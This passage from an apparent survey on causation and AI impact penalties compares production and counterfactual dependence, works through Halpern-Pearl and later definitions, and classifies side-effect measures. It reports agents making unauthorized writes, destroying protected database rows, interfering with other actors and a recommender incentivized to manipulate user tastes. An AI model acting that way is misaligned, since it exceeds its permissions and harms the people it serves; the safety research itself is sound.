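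Hall still counts dependence as a kind of causation, partly because there seems to be no other way for absences to be causes, and partly because of its role in decisions. For example, consider a poor player who only wants the team to win. The team is certain to win if the player sits out and will probably lose if the player takes part. The player should obviously sit out, even though only by playing could they help to produce a victory. Abrams can reply that decisions require information about dependence whether or not dependence is causation. This reply looks fair, and it makes the dispute less important for an impact penalty, because the designer has to choose which relation to penalise whether or not dependence is called causation.

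Hall adds that people sometimes care about who produces an outcome as well as whether it happens. If something terrible will happen whatever you do, you may still care a great deal about not helping to produce it. Even then, your decision is based on counterfactual dependence, because whether you help to produce the outcome depends on what you do.

On a related view, facts about which acts make a difference rest on facts about physical causation. Glynn, in *Causal Foundationalism with a Difference*, attributes this view to the philosopher Alyssa Ney and objects that "physical causation" is ambiguous. On one reading, the view makes difference-making less fundamental, but Ney's arguments do not support it. On the other, her arguments support the view, but difference-making may be no less fundamental.

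Hall's argument is most vulnerable in how it groups the theses. Even if Dependence and Omissions each conflict with the other theses, it does not follow that these two belong together, or that Transitivity, Locality and Intrinsicness do. Hall admits this, and defends the grouping only as the most cautious hypothesis until somebody finds a further conflict. Other philosophers expect more than two relations. Hitchcock (2003), in *Of Humean Bondage*, rejects the search for "the" causal relation and wants an account of the many ways events can be connected. *Comments on Longworth and Weber* argues for a seemingly endless array of relations, which people group under the label "causal" in different ways for different purposes.

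The blueprint strategy has its own problem because "matching" is vague. Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's, so her rock's path differs slightly from its path when she throws alone. Hall must therefore accept an imperfect match, but *Two Concepts of Causation* does not specify how imperfect it may be. The argument for two concepts still holds, since it needs only exact copies, but nobody could program a computer to identify producers without deciding how close a match must be.

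Whether something counts as a producer can also depend on how detailed the description is. Hall describes a unit that fires only when it receives signals from two neurons, and both signals appear to produce the firing. Inside the unit, however, one signal only blocks a component that would have stopped the other. Hall concludes that the neuron sending the blocking signal is a producer under the coarser description but not under the finer one. Engineers describe most machines by what their parts do, so an impact penalty based on production would have to specify how much internal detail to consider.

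### Attempts at a single account

De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Confusion and Bad Arguments in the Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, think Hall argues better than two prominent defenders of a single concept of causation, though they do not decide whether he is right. Hall wants to describe how people use the word "cause", and he treats people's judgements about cases as evidence even when they count against him. Phil Dowe, who analyses causation in terms of physical quantities such as energy, uses such judgements to refute his rivals. But when people's judgements about omissions conflict with his own theory, he reclassifies those cases as "quasi-causation". De Vreese and Weber object that he gives no reason for correcting people's judgements there and not elsewhere.

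De Vreese and Weber also criticize James Woodward, who takes a cause to be anything one could manipulate to change an effect. Woodward regards the escort pilot as straightforwardly a cause of the bombing and supports this with an example from genetics. The bacterium *E. coli* makes certain enzymes only when lactose is present, because a substance formed from lactose disables a protein that would otherwise block the genes. Biologists call the substance a cause of the enzymes, although it acts only by removing an obstacle. De Vreese and Weber reply that the example supports Hall as much as Woodward, because biologists also call this "negative control", as opposed to "positive control", in which a substance switches the genes on directly.

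De Vreese and Weber also describe the ways one could oppose Hall. One is to find a cause that involves neither dependence nor production. Hall himself suggests one by adding a second escort who would have shot down the fighter if the first had not. The bombing no longer depends on the first pilot, and the first pilot does not help to produce it, but many people would still give that pilot some of the credit. Another way is to find a case of production or dependence that is not causation. In an example by Francis Longworth, a drunk driver runs a red light and hits a man who is driving steadily along an empty highway. Few people would call the man's steady driving a cause of the accident. This is a problem for an account of everyday speech, but less of a problem for the broad concept Hall says he is analysing.

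Neither kind of example would show that causation is a single concept, since Hall could add a third relation or tighten his definitions of production and dependence. Defending a single concept requires finding something that production and dependence share and that non-causes lack. De Vreese and Weber think it would be hard, but not impossible, to do this without making the concept uninformative.

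In *Causal Reality*, a 2013 talk, Strevens proposes that causation is unified by a single causal "stuff" in the world rather than by the meaning of the word, and that people talk about this stuff at two levels, one more concrete and the other more abstract. This would explain why both ways of talking seem to be about causation, and it would keep Hall's distinction as a difference between levels. A designer would still have to decide which level the penalty should use.

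*Causation, Production, and Dependence* (Gallow, 2018) offers a more detailed theory using structural equations. It defines production as an uninterrupted process in which each variable departs from its normal or resting state. Whether a model shows such a process can depend on how many intermediate steps it includes, so Gallow weakens the relation until leaving out an inessential variable can no longer remove a cause. This gives a single concept of causation, for which production is sufficient but not necessary. The theory also requires someone to specify which state of each variable is normal.

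## Actual causation in structural-equation models

Gallow's theory is one of many attempts to define causation with structural equations. Most of these attempts are about actual causation, in which one particular event causes another. "David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer" is a claim about actual causation, whereas "smoking causes cancer" is a general claim. An impact penalty depends on claims about actual causation because it penalizes an agent for what the agent did on one occasion.

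The standard definition of actual causation comes from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015, and researchers call the result the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

### The three clauses

Let $X$ be a variable, or a group of variables, with the actual value $x$, and let $\varphi$ be the outcome. In a given model and context, $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if three clauses hold:

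1. $X = x$ and $\varphi$ both actually happened.
2. There is a set $W$ of other variables, with actual values $w$, and an alternative value $x'$ for $X$, such that $[X \leftarrow x',\, W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
3. No smaller part of $X$ satisfies the first two clauses.

Clause 2 is the main test. We change the suspected cause, hold a set $W$ of other variables at their actual values, and solve the remaining equations. The clause holds if the outcome disappears for at least one choice of $W$. Clause 3 removes superfluous events from a cause. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also satisfy clause 2, but clause 3 rules out the combination because the sneeze is unnecessary. When a cause consists of several events, Halpern calls each of them part of a cause, and this term applies to each event in a symmetric overdetermination.

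The set $W$ may be empty, in which case clause 2 reduces to the but-for test of whether the outcome would disappear if the suspected cause were different. If the bracket above the vase holds, for example, the arm's movement passes that test and is therefore an actual cause of the breakage. Halpern proves that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions of the definition. The definition also counts some single events that fail the test as causes.

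The earlier versions also let us hold variables at values they never had. For example, we could show that Suzy's throw was a cause by imagining that Billy did not throw. But this also made some events count as causes when they had done nothing. Suppose one man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third man loads his own gun and kills a prisoner with it. The 2001 version counts the first man's loading as a cause of the death, because it would have mattered if the second man had fired and the third had not. The modified definition does not count it, because the third man's shot stays as it was and the prisoner dies whether or not the first man loads the gun.

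### Early preemption in equations

Suppose a software agent deletes a shared folder. A cleanup script would have deleted the folder that night, but the script acts only if the folder is still there. Let $A = 1$ if the agent deletes the folder, $B = 1$ if the backup (the script) deletes it, and $D = 1$ if it is gone by morning. The equations are

$$B = 1 - A, \qquad D = \max(A, B).$$

In the actual situation $A = 1$, so $B = 0$ and $D = 1$. If we change only $A$, the script takes over and the folder is still lost:

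$$[A \leftarrow 0]\,D = 1.$$

The agent's deletion therefore fails the but-for test. But the script did not in fact delete anything, so clause 2 allows us to hold $B$ at 0:

$$[A \leftarrow 0,\, B \leftarrow 0]\,D = 0.$$

The folder now survives, so the agent's deletion is an actual cause of its loss. Yablo used the same idea when he held fixed that Billy's rock never touched the bottle, but here we can hold fixed only the values of variables in the model.

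### Late preemption in equations

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) analyze a case from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. It would have killed him if he had still been alive.

Let $H = 1$ if Batman has a heart attack, $C = 1$ if the cannonball hits him, and $D = 1$ if he dies. A model with only these variables would have the equation $D = \max(H, C)$, which treats the two events alike, as the first model of the vase did. Beckers and colleagues therefore add $S$, for whether his heart stops, and $K$, for whether the cannonball kills him:

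$$S = H, \qquad K = \min(1 - S,\, C), \qquad D = \max(S, K).$$

According to the middle equation, the cannonball kills Batman only if it hits him while his heart is still beating. The table gives the solutions for the actual situation and three changes to it.

| | $H$ | $C$ | $S$ | $K$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual situation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No heart attack | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
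| No heart attack, $K$ held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No cannonball | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The heart attack fails the but-for test but satisfies clause 2 when we hold $K$ at its actual value. The cannonball is not a cause. Without it, Batman's heart still stops, so he dies whichever other variables we hold at their actual values.

The same repair works for the vase. We add a variable for whether the shelf lands on a whole vase, and its actual value is 0. If we hold it at 0 and prevent the arm from moving, the vase stays intact, so the arm's movement is a cause and the shelf's fall is not. Structural equations can separate the arm from the shelf, as Hall's analysis of production does, if the model includes a variable for whether the backup process was completed.

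Beckers and Vennekens, in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation*, object to this way of modelling late preemption. In the usual model of Suzy and Billy, the equation for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle includes Suzy's rock, although her rock has no role in the mechanism that carries his. They also doubt that we should hold his miss fixed. Billy's throw is accurate in the story, so it is hard to make sense of a situation in which Suzy does not throw and his rock still misses.

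Halpern's model does not have to assume that Suzy is always faster, since the context can determine whose rock arrives first. The model can also give each moment its own variable, but Halpern finds that this changes nothing essential. Beckers and Vennekens accept the first repair, but think the deeper fault is that the model uses an equation about a mechanism to record an order in time.

### A compromise between dependence and production

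Beckers and Vennekens record the order of events separately. Their model of late preemption is symmetrical, so that the bottle shatters if either rock arrives, and a list of times accompanies the equations. They then define production in two steps. A fact $C$ directly produces $E$ if it belongs to a set of actual facts that satisfies two conditions:

- By the equation for $E$, the set is enough to guarantee $E$, but would not be enough without $C$.
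- Every fact in the set is in place by the time $E$ happens.

One event produces another when a chain of direct production links them. Billy's rock arrives after the bottle has shattered, so its arrival does not produce the shattering. The cannonball also arrives too late.

The facts in a chain can be absences, which Hall's concept of production excludes. Both signals in Hall's two-neuron unit therefore count as producers, no matter how detailed our description of the unit is. Beckers and Vennekens think Hall accepted two concepts of causation only because he had not found a compromise between them, and they report that he had abandoned this view by 2007.

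Their own compromise treats dependence as sufficient but not necessary for causation, and production as necessary but not sufficient. They define $C$ as an actual cause of $E$ if

- $C$ produces $E$, and
- if $C$ had not happened, its absence would not have produced $E$.

$E$ provably depends on $C$ exactly when $C$ produces $E$ and the absence of $C$ would have produced the absence of $E$. Dependence is therefore stricter than production, and causation falls between them. When Suzy's rock shatters a bottle that Billy's rock would otherwise have broken, the shattering does not depend on her throw. Her throw is still a cause, because it produced the shattering and her not throwing would not have helped Billy's rock break the bottle.

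The second condition is there because of cases like Hall's railway switch. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the left-hand track instead of the right, and the tracks rejoin before the station. The flip produces the train's arrival via the left-hand track, but it is not a cause because not flipping the switch would also have produced the arrival, via the right-hand track.

The deleted folder has the same structure. The agent's deletion produces the loss, but leaving the folder alone would have set off the script, which would also have produced the loss. The agent did not cause the loss under Beckers and Vennekens's definition, but it did under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition.

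They would reply that nobody can be sure the script would have worked. If we add a variable for whether it works, and leave its value open because the script never ran, then the folder survives in one possible continuation, so the deletion is a cause. They compare this with a case in which someone catches a cricket ball heading for a brick wall with a window behind it. Most people deny that the catch saved the window, because brick walls always stop cricket balls.

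This explains why people judge switches and early preemption differently, but it loses much of the definition's advantage over the but-for test. Beckers and Vennekens say that in an uncertain situation, an outcome depends on an act if it might not have happened without the act. In this sense, the loss of the folder depends on the deletion only when the script is unreliable. Their definition therefore gives the same answers for the folder as a but-for test that allows for uncertainty. It differs from the but-for test in late preemption, where the backup is already under way.

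### Same equations, different verdicts

In *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007), Hall objected that two situations can have the same equations and values but call for different verdicts about what caused what. A story by Hitchcock, similar in structure to one of Hall's examples, illustrates the problem. A bodyguard puts a harmless antidote in a man's coffee. An accomplice then adds poison, which the antidote neutralizes, and the man survives. The accomplice wanted only to make the bodyguard look good, and would not have added the poison if the antidote had not been there.

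Let $A = 1$ if the bodyguard adds the antidote, $B = 1$ if the accomplice leaves the poison out, and $D = 1$ if the man survives. Then $B = 1 - A$ and $D = \max(A, B)$, and the actual values are $A = 1$, $B = 0$ and $D = 1$. The deleted-folder example has the same equations and values. The modified definition therefore holds fixed that the poison is in the coffee and counts the antidote as a cause of the man's survival. Most people disagree, since the antidote only removed a danger that adding it had created. Yet it seems right that the agent's deletion caused the loss of the folder.

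Another pair of cases shares the equation $D = \max(A, B)$ with both $A$ and $B$ equal to 1. In one, lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest. In the other, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and a bodyguard who does not know this adds an antidote. Either the restraint or the antidote is enough for the man to survive. People tend to call both the lightning and the match causes of the fire, but few would say an antidote to a poison nobody used saved the man's life. Under the modified definition, each of the four events is part of a cause.

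The usual reply adds information about what is normal. Halpern and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are, and require the situation used in clause 2 to be at least as normal as the actual one. In the staged poisoning, the accomplice would have to add poison although there is no antidote, which contradicts the story. In the unused poison example, the assassin would have to poison the coffee while the bodyguard does nothing. Halpern considers this situation and the actual one incomparable in normality, so it does not meet the requirement. In both cases the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

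It is less clear how the reply keeps the agent's deletion as a cause. The situation it uses, in which the folder is still present and the script fails to delete it, also contradicts the story. To get different verdicts, someone has to judge that a script's failing to run is more normal than an unprompted poisoning. That judgement is plausible, but it does not come from the equations. A designer who used this definition in an impact penalty would have to supply such rankings, but an impact penalty is supposed to work without a full description of how the world should be.

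Beckers and Vennekens do not appeal to normality. They distinguish the unused poison from the forest fire by timing. The assassin refrained first, so the coffee was already safe when the antidote went in. They treat the staged poisoning as a switch, in which the man would have survived with or without the antidote, and attribute any disagreement to doubts about whether the accomplice would have held back.

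### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

The definition in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) removes the backup by deleting a link from the model. If we delete the link between Billy's rock hitting the bottle and the bottle shattering, the equation for the shattering becomes nondeterministic. The bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits it, and otherwise it may or may not shatter. Without Suzy's throw the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Every deletion that could help Billy's throw count as a cause also disconnects it from the bottle, so his throw is not a cause.

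Beckers holds that the purpose of causal claims is to learn and communicate the structure of a model, and justifies the definition by that purpose rather than by people's judgments about examples. This weakens Hall's objection but does not answer it, because the definition uses only the equations and the actual values, so it too must classify the deleted folder and the staged poisoning the same way.

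Other recent work writes the definition in a different language. Halpern and Pass give a version that applies to Lewis's possible worlds as well as to equations, and that lets the user specify which facts may be held fixed. Yablo had left this choice implicit in the word "natural". *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) also uses Lewis's counterfactuals instead of setting variables by hand, and its definition is equivalent to Halpern's for models without feedback loops. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) describes the world through sequences of actions, and argues that a definition very close to the but-for test is enough in a setting this detailed.

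None of these definitions has ended the debate over what counts as an actual cause. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) mentions authors who have stopped looking for a single definition and argue for several. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition remains in use. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses it partly because it is easier to compute than its predecessors.

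### The cost of finding causes

It is still much harder to compute than the but-for test. For an action with one alternative, the but-for test requires solving the equations once more with the action changed. Clause 2 may require trying every set of variables that could be held fixed. There are 1,024 such sets with 10 variables and more than a billion with 30.

Halpern proves that deciding whether a given event or group of events is an actual cause is DP-complete. A problem in the class DP combines two questions, whether one search has a solution and whether another has none. In both searches, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, even if finding one takes very long. Clause 2 requires that a suitable set of variables to hold fixed exists, and clause 3 requires that no smaller cause exists. A DP-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and every known method for solving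 such problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

When the candidate cause is a single event, clause 3 holds automatically, so only the first question remains and the problem is NP-complete. This is the relevant result for a penalty that assesses one action at a time. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014) placed the problem under the 2005 version of the definition one level higher in the standard hierarchy of computational difficulty.

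Beckers and colleagues doubt that this matters in practice, because they expect models of harm to have so few variables and possible values that a computer can check every possibility. Woydt and colleagues present the first algorithm guaranteed to list all the actual causes of an outcome and nothing else. It supposes that the outcome did not happen and works backwards through the equations to find which combinations of values would allow that. It was practical on randomly generated models with up to 15 two-valued variables.

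Fifteen variables may be enough to investigate one accident. An impact penalty is more demanding because it has to cover changes that nobody anticipated, and training the agent may require a new calculation at every step. Someone also has to supply the equations. Woydt and colleagues take them as given and treat obtaining them as a separate problem.

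## Which concept of causation existing penalties use

Most existing impact penalties compare the actual state with a baseline, without identifying which process led to which outcome. With an inaction baseline, this comparison amounts to a but-for test. A designer who bases a penalty on actual causes needs equations, a choice of facts to hold fixed and perhaps a ranking of what is normal, none of which the baseline comparison requires.

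### The argument in premises

The argument for this has two premises.

1. The penalty is zero when the actual state and the baseline are the same.
2. An inaction baseline is the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing, either since the start or in place of its last action.

An outcome that would have happened without the agent's act is in both the baseline and the actual state, so it adds nothing to the penalty.

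The first premise follows from the form of the deviation measures. Krakovna and colleagues treat relative reachability and attainable utility as two cases of one formula,

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big),$$

where $x$ ranges over states to reach or reward functions to satisfy, $V_x(s)$ is how well the agent could do on $x$ from state $s$, and $w_x$ is a weight. The function $f$ either keeps only losses or takes the absolute value. If the two states are the same, every difference is zero and so is the sum. The formula also works outcome by outcome in simple cases. In the room with two vases, suppose the robot breaks both, but the shelf would have broken the left one anyway. The robot can then reach two states where the baseline allows four, so the penalty is 2/8, exactly what it would be if the shelf had broken the left vase and the robot only the right.

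Designers have described this exemption in causal terms. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Victoria Krakovna, posting on LessWrong as Vika (2020), wrote that designers use a baseline "to filter out effects that were not caused by the agent". She argued that if somebody dies and nobody ever deployed the agent, the death is not part of the agent's impact. That is true of a world in which the agent did nothing, but the agent could still have caused the same death in a world where it acted.

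The filter relies on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that if the agent did not cause an outcome, the outcome is in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues use this claim to argue that an inaction baseline prevents interference, and it holds as long as an act causes whatever depends on it, which most philosophers accept. The second is the converse, that if an outcome is in the baseline, the agent did not cause it. Preemption is a counterexample to the second claim, so the filter removes some outcomes that the agent caused, along with all those it did not. Anyone who accepts both claims treats dependence as necessary and sufficient for causation, which is the simple counterfactual analysis that Lewis and Hall found inadequate.

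A designer can use a penalty that measures counterfactual dependence without believing that causation is counterfactual dependence. Turner and colleagues justify the attainable utility penalty by the need to correct mistaken rewards, not by a theory of causation. If a shelf was about to break a vase anyway, breaking it first makes no difference to what the agent can do with the vase after it is corrected, so dependence is the right relation for that purpose. Turner and colleagues read each baseline as an assumption about what arranges the world to suit the correct goal. The starting-state baseline assumes that people had arranged it before the agent began. The initial inaction baseline assumes that processes already under way at the start will arrange it, and the stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep rearranging it in response to the agent.

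### Measures that count every change

The starting-state baseline compares the actual world with its own earlier state, not with a counterfactual world. It therefore attributes every change to the agent, including the movement of a clock's hands in an example from Turner and colleagues. It counts the vase that the robot broke before the shelf could, as a measure of production should. But it would also count the vase if the robot had never moved and the shelf had broken it.

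If the robot cannot reach the shelf to save the vase, knocking the vase over adds only one step's penalty compared with keeping still. Training depends on that difference, so the starting-state baseline gives the robot almost no reason to avoid knocking the vase over, even though it counts the broken vase in the penalty.

Turner's first proposal, whitelisting, also made no counterfactual comparison in its original form. The software divides a scene into objects and estimates what each one is, such as a vase or a heap of shards. Designers supply examples of acceptable changes, and the agent is penalized for any other change in proportion to how much the estimates shift. In 100 small random grid worlds, an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while one with a whitelist broke none at moderate levels of sensor noise. But the agent is penalized when a vase turns into shards no matter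 who broke it, so it has a reason to stop other people from breaking vases too. Turner called this form of interference clinginess.

To remove it, Turner added a comparison with inaction. At each step the software predicts what will follow if the agent acts and if it does nothing, then penalizes effects that appear only in the first prediction and actually occur. Two effects count as the same only if they happen at the same step, in the same way and to the same objects. If an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, an agent that does similar damage a moment earlier is still penalized. This is another form of the time-and-manner repair to the simple analysis. It distinguishes the robot from the shelf, but if a backup were as exact as the Smart Rock, the agent's effect would match the one predicted under inaction and go unpenalized.

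### Future-task rewards

Future-task rewards, a later proposal by Krakovna and colleagues, show even more clearly how adding a baseline changes the relation. They replace the penalty with a bonus for remaining able to do other things. When the current task ends, and with a small probability at each earlier step, the software sets a hypothetical new task $i$, which is to reach a goal state drawn at random from all possible states. If the best route from the present state $s$ takes $N_i(s)$ steps, the task is worth the expected value of $\gamma^{N_i(s)}$, with $\gamma$ again just below 1. The bonus is the average of these values over all tasks, multiplied by a weight. Breaking a vase lowers the bonus because nobody can then put flowers in the vase. The older idea of rewarding an agent for keeping its actions reversible is the special case in which the only future task is to return to the starting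 state.

In this basic form, a vase lost to the shelf lowers the bonus as much as a vase lost to the robot, and in the sushi grid world the agent interfered. Krakovna and colleagues therefore added a reference agent. It starts the imagined task from the initial inaction baseline, while the real agent starts from the actual state, and whichever arrives first has to wait for the other. The task is then worth

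$$V_i(s_t, s'_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_t),\, N_i(s'_t))}\big].$$

If the shelf has already broken the vase in the baseline, the reference agent can never reach a state with a whole vase, so the maximum is infinite and the task is worth nothing, whether or not the robot spared the vase. In a deterministic environment, the formula gives the same incentives as relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues prove that no policy earns a larger bonus than doing nothing. Adding the reference agent makes the measure count only the lost options that depend on the actual agent, rather than every lost option.

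Chance complicates the comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase in 10% of runs. They want to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened in that particular run, rather than with an average over runs, so that the agent leaves the person alone in those 10% of cases and leaves the vase alone in the rest. A simulator allows this if one fixes the random seed, the number that determines all the chance events, but they do not see how anyone could do it in the real world. The refinement turns the measure into a but-for test on a single occasion. An agent could therefore break the vase without penalty in the 10% of runs where the person was about to do so.

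### A world in which nobody switched the AI on

The oldest of these proposals averages over chance instead. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, compare worlds in which the AI runs with worlds in which it never did. They imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through. They describe a world $w$ by a list $V_w$ of the values of perhaps billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. One of their penalties is

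$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|,$$

the largest difference that the signal makes to the probability of any such list. An AI cannot take over much of the world, they hope, without disturbing some of the variables.

Applied to the vase alone, this measures how much the vase's breaking depends on the robot's running. Suppose the robot is sure to break the vase if it runs, and the bracket has a 90% chance of giving way by evening. The probability of a broken vase in the evening is 1 if the robot runs and 0.9 if it does not, so the difference is 0.1. If the bracket were certain to hold, the difference would be 1. The robot's penalty therefore shrinks as the bracket becomes more likely to give way.

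The formula uses conditional probabilities, which measure evidence rather than causation. A falling barometer makes a storm more probable without causing it. If a power cut could both block the signal and close the stock exchange, a blocked signal would be evidence of a closed exchange, and $R$ would count the difference as the AI's impact. Armstrong and Levinstein say in a footnote that they use conditional probability for simplicity, and that anyone interested in the causal consequences of $X$ might prefer a counterfactual supposition. The choice matters less in their setup, where a gas interrupts the signal at random in one wire, because that interruption should have few causes in common with the stock exchange closing.

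They also mention a different drawback of the wire. If the signal failed, people would probably try again, so the AI would run a little late in the baseline and most of its effects would happen anyway. They suggest that designers could make the AI disregard later attempts to switch it on.

The measure is narrower than a but-for test in one respect: it counts only changes that one could predict beforehand from knowing that the AI was on. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, after which the voter's choice decides a close election. The result depends on the breakfast, but they do not want to count it, because many other trivial things could have changed the vote. Something like this restriction seems necessary for any measure based on dependence. As Lindner and colleagues point out, in a chaotic environment nearly any act alters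 most of what comes later. The inaction baselines then penalize every act heavily, and the agent does best to do nothing.

### Restricting the routes of influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, consider the route by which an act has its effect, which sounds closer to production. Their main example is a content recommender that could get more reward by making its users' tastes easier to predict. They call such tastes delicate state, meaning a part of the world that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. To remove the recommender's incentive to change tastes, they propose training it on a reward that excludes any gain made through the delicate state. The training software calculates what the reward would be if the agent took action $a$ while the delicate state developed as it would have under a default action $\bar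 a$.

This is not an impact penalty, because it does not penalize the agent for changing the delicate state, which the agent may still do as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the state to be stable, meaning that it is unlikely to be harmed unless someone is trying to influence it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when used as a mallet.

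The vase can test whether a designer could use the same calculation to measure impact. Let $A = 1$ if the arm hits the vase, $K = 1$ if the shelf lands on a whole vase and $B = 1$ if the vase ends up broken. The shelf falls in any case, so $K = 1 - A$. Either event breaks the vase, so $B = \max(A, K)$. We want the arm's effect on the vase along the direct route only, with stillness as the default. The definition that Farquhar and colleagues take from Judea Pearl holds $K$ at 1, its value under the default. The vase then breaks whether $A$ is 1 or 0, so the effect along the direct route is zero.

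The result changes if we swap the two actions, taking the bump as the reference and stillness as the alternative. $K$ then keeps its actual value of 0, and $B$ falls from 1 to 0 when the arm stays still. This is the same calculation as in the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, which holds facts fixed as they actually were. Path-specific effects can therefore detect preemption, but only when the reference is what actually happened, and a designer who wants a safe default will naturally use that default as the reference instead. The designer also needs a causal model because, as Farquhar and colleagues note, experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects longer than a single time step in this setting.

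### Side-effect measures for language-model agents

Reinforcement-learning researchers built the measures above into the agent's reward. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers studying language-model agents have mostly tested for side effects during evaluation. These tests still need a rule for which changes to attribute to the agent.

Several of the tests compare a database before and after the agent has used it. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) gives each run a fresh copy, subtracts the starting contents from the final contents, ignores columns that change by themselves, such as timestamps, and checks what remains against a specification of damage for the task. This is a starting-state baseline with a short list of exceptions. In a sandbox where nobody else writes to the database, it gives the same results as an inaction baseline, but in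 a shared system the results would differ. One of Khurdi's tasks forbids a change until an advisory board has approved it. Suppose the board was going to approve the change that afternoon. By evening an inaction baseline would show no difference, but Khurdi's test would still record damage. Khurdi calls such damage irreversible because undoing the change does not supply the missing authorization.

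Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, add a recovery drill. After the agent has finished, they try to restore the data with the database's own tools and count only the loss that remains. With default settings, agents permanently destroyed protected rows in none of 432 trials on the database system Apache Cassandra, and in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, so the drill could undo those losses. The result therefore depends on what can happen after the act, as reachability does, but not on what would have happened without the act.

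The test closest to production comes from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which covers 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The software goes through the record of the agent's tool calls and extracts each write, meaning each successful call that changed something. Collateral damage is then

$$CD = W \setminus A,$$

the set $W$ of the agent's writes with the set $A$ of authorized writes taken out. Across 11 models, 15.2% of runs included collateral damage, and so did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

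This formula does not use an alternative world. If an agent deletes a shared folder without permission, the deletion counts even if a cleanup script would have removed the folder that night. If the script deletes the folder first, the agent's attempt changes nothing and does not count. Both results are right about production. However, the test counts only the first step in a chain of production. If an unauthorized email leads a colleague to cancel a meeting, the email counts but the cancellation does not. The method also needs a complete record of what the agent did and a list of what it was allowed to do. Software tools can supply the record, but a robot's arm does not automatically record everything it touches. Impact penalties were also meant to avoid the need for a list of permissions.

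Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the attainable-utility formula to language-model agents, replacing attainable rewards with scores from a group of evaluators, which can be smaller models or simple rules. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious default, such as deferring to a person. The formula still compares the action with inaction, but the evaluators may score actions on any grounds, so it doesn't determine whether the penalty follows counterfactual dependence or causal production. For example, an evaluator that predicts the state of the disk next morning would give the same score to deleting the doomed folder and leaving it alone, while one that marks down unrequested deletions would give deleting it a lower score.

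*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports experiments with a penalty on agents that do each other favours, some of which harm an absent team. Penalizing harmful favours reduced the rate of harm in favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, though the agents also granted fewer favours. The experiments also tried feedback that uses a counterfactual comparison to identify which code led to the broken tests, which again applies the concept of dependence, in this case to edits.

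The table classifies all these measures by two cases. In one, the agent does damage that would have happened anyway. In the other, the damage happens while the agent is idle.

| Measure | Compared with | Counts damage by the agent that would have happened anyway? | Counts damage while the agent is idle? | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-state baseline | the world when the agent began | yes | yes | none, since every change counts |
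| Whitelisting, first form | a list of permitted changes | yes | yes | none, since every unlisted change counts |
| Whitelisting with a what-if | predicted effects of inaction | yes, unless time and manner match | no | dependence, with finely distinguished effects |
| Relative reachability or attainable utility, with an inaction baseline | options after inaction | only for a difference in timing or manner | no | dependence |
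| Future tasks, no baseline | nothing | yes | yes | none, since every lost option counts |
| Future tasks, with a baseline | options after inaction | only for a difference in timing or manner | no | dependence |
| AI never switched on | probabilities given a blocked signal | only if the backup is uncertain | no | dependence, estimated from evidence |
| Path-specific objective | delicate state under a default action | no penalty | no penalty | dependence along chosen routes |
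| Before-and-after database tests | the database at the start | yes | yes, if another program does it | none, since every change outside the exceptions counts |
| Authorized-write test | a list of authorized writes | yes | no | production, for one step |
| Evaluators' scores | scores of a cautious default | depends on the evaluators | no | depends on the evaluators |

### Options instead of outcomes

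Relative reachability and attainable utility are but-for tests only in a qualified sense, because they compare what the agent could still do, not what has happened. If a robot carries a vase into the next room and could carry it back, the vase's location depends on the robot, but there is no loss of undiscounted reachability. If the robot locks the vase in a cabinet and melts the only key, the vase is intact, but the robot can no longer reach any state in which it is on the table. Both penalties still test for dependence, but they test whether the agent's options depend on its act.

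Attainable utility measures changes in the agent's own options. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner remarks that it would not register a vase broken on the other side of the planet, since the breakage is too distant to affect what the agent can achieve. The penalty would be zero even if the breakage depended on the agent's act and the act also produced it.

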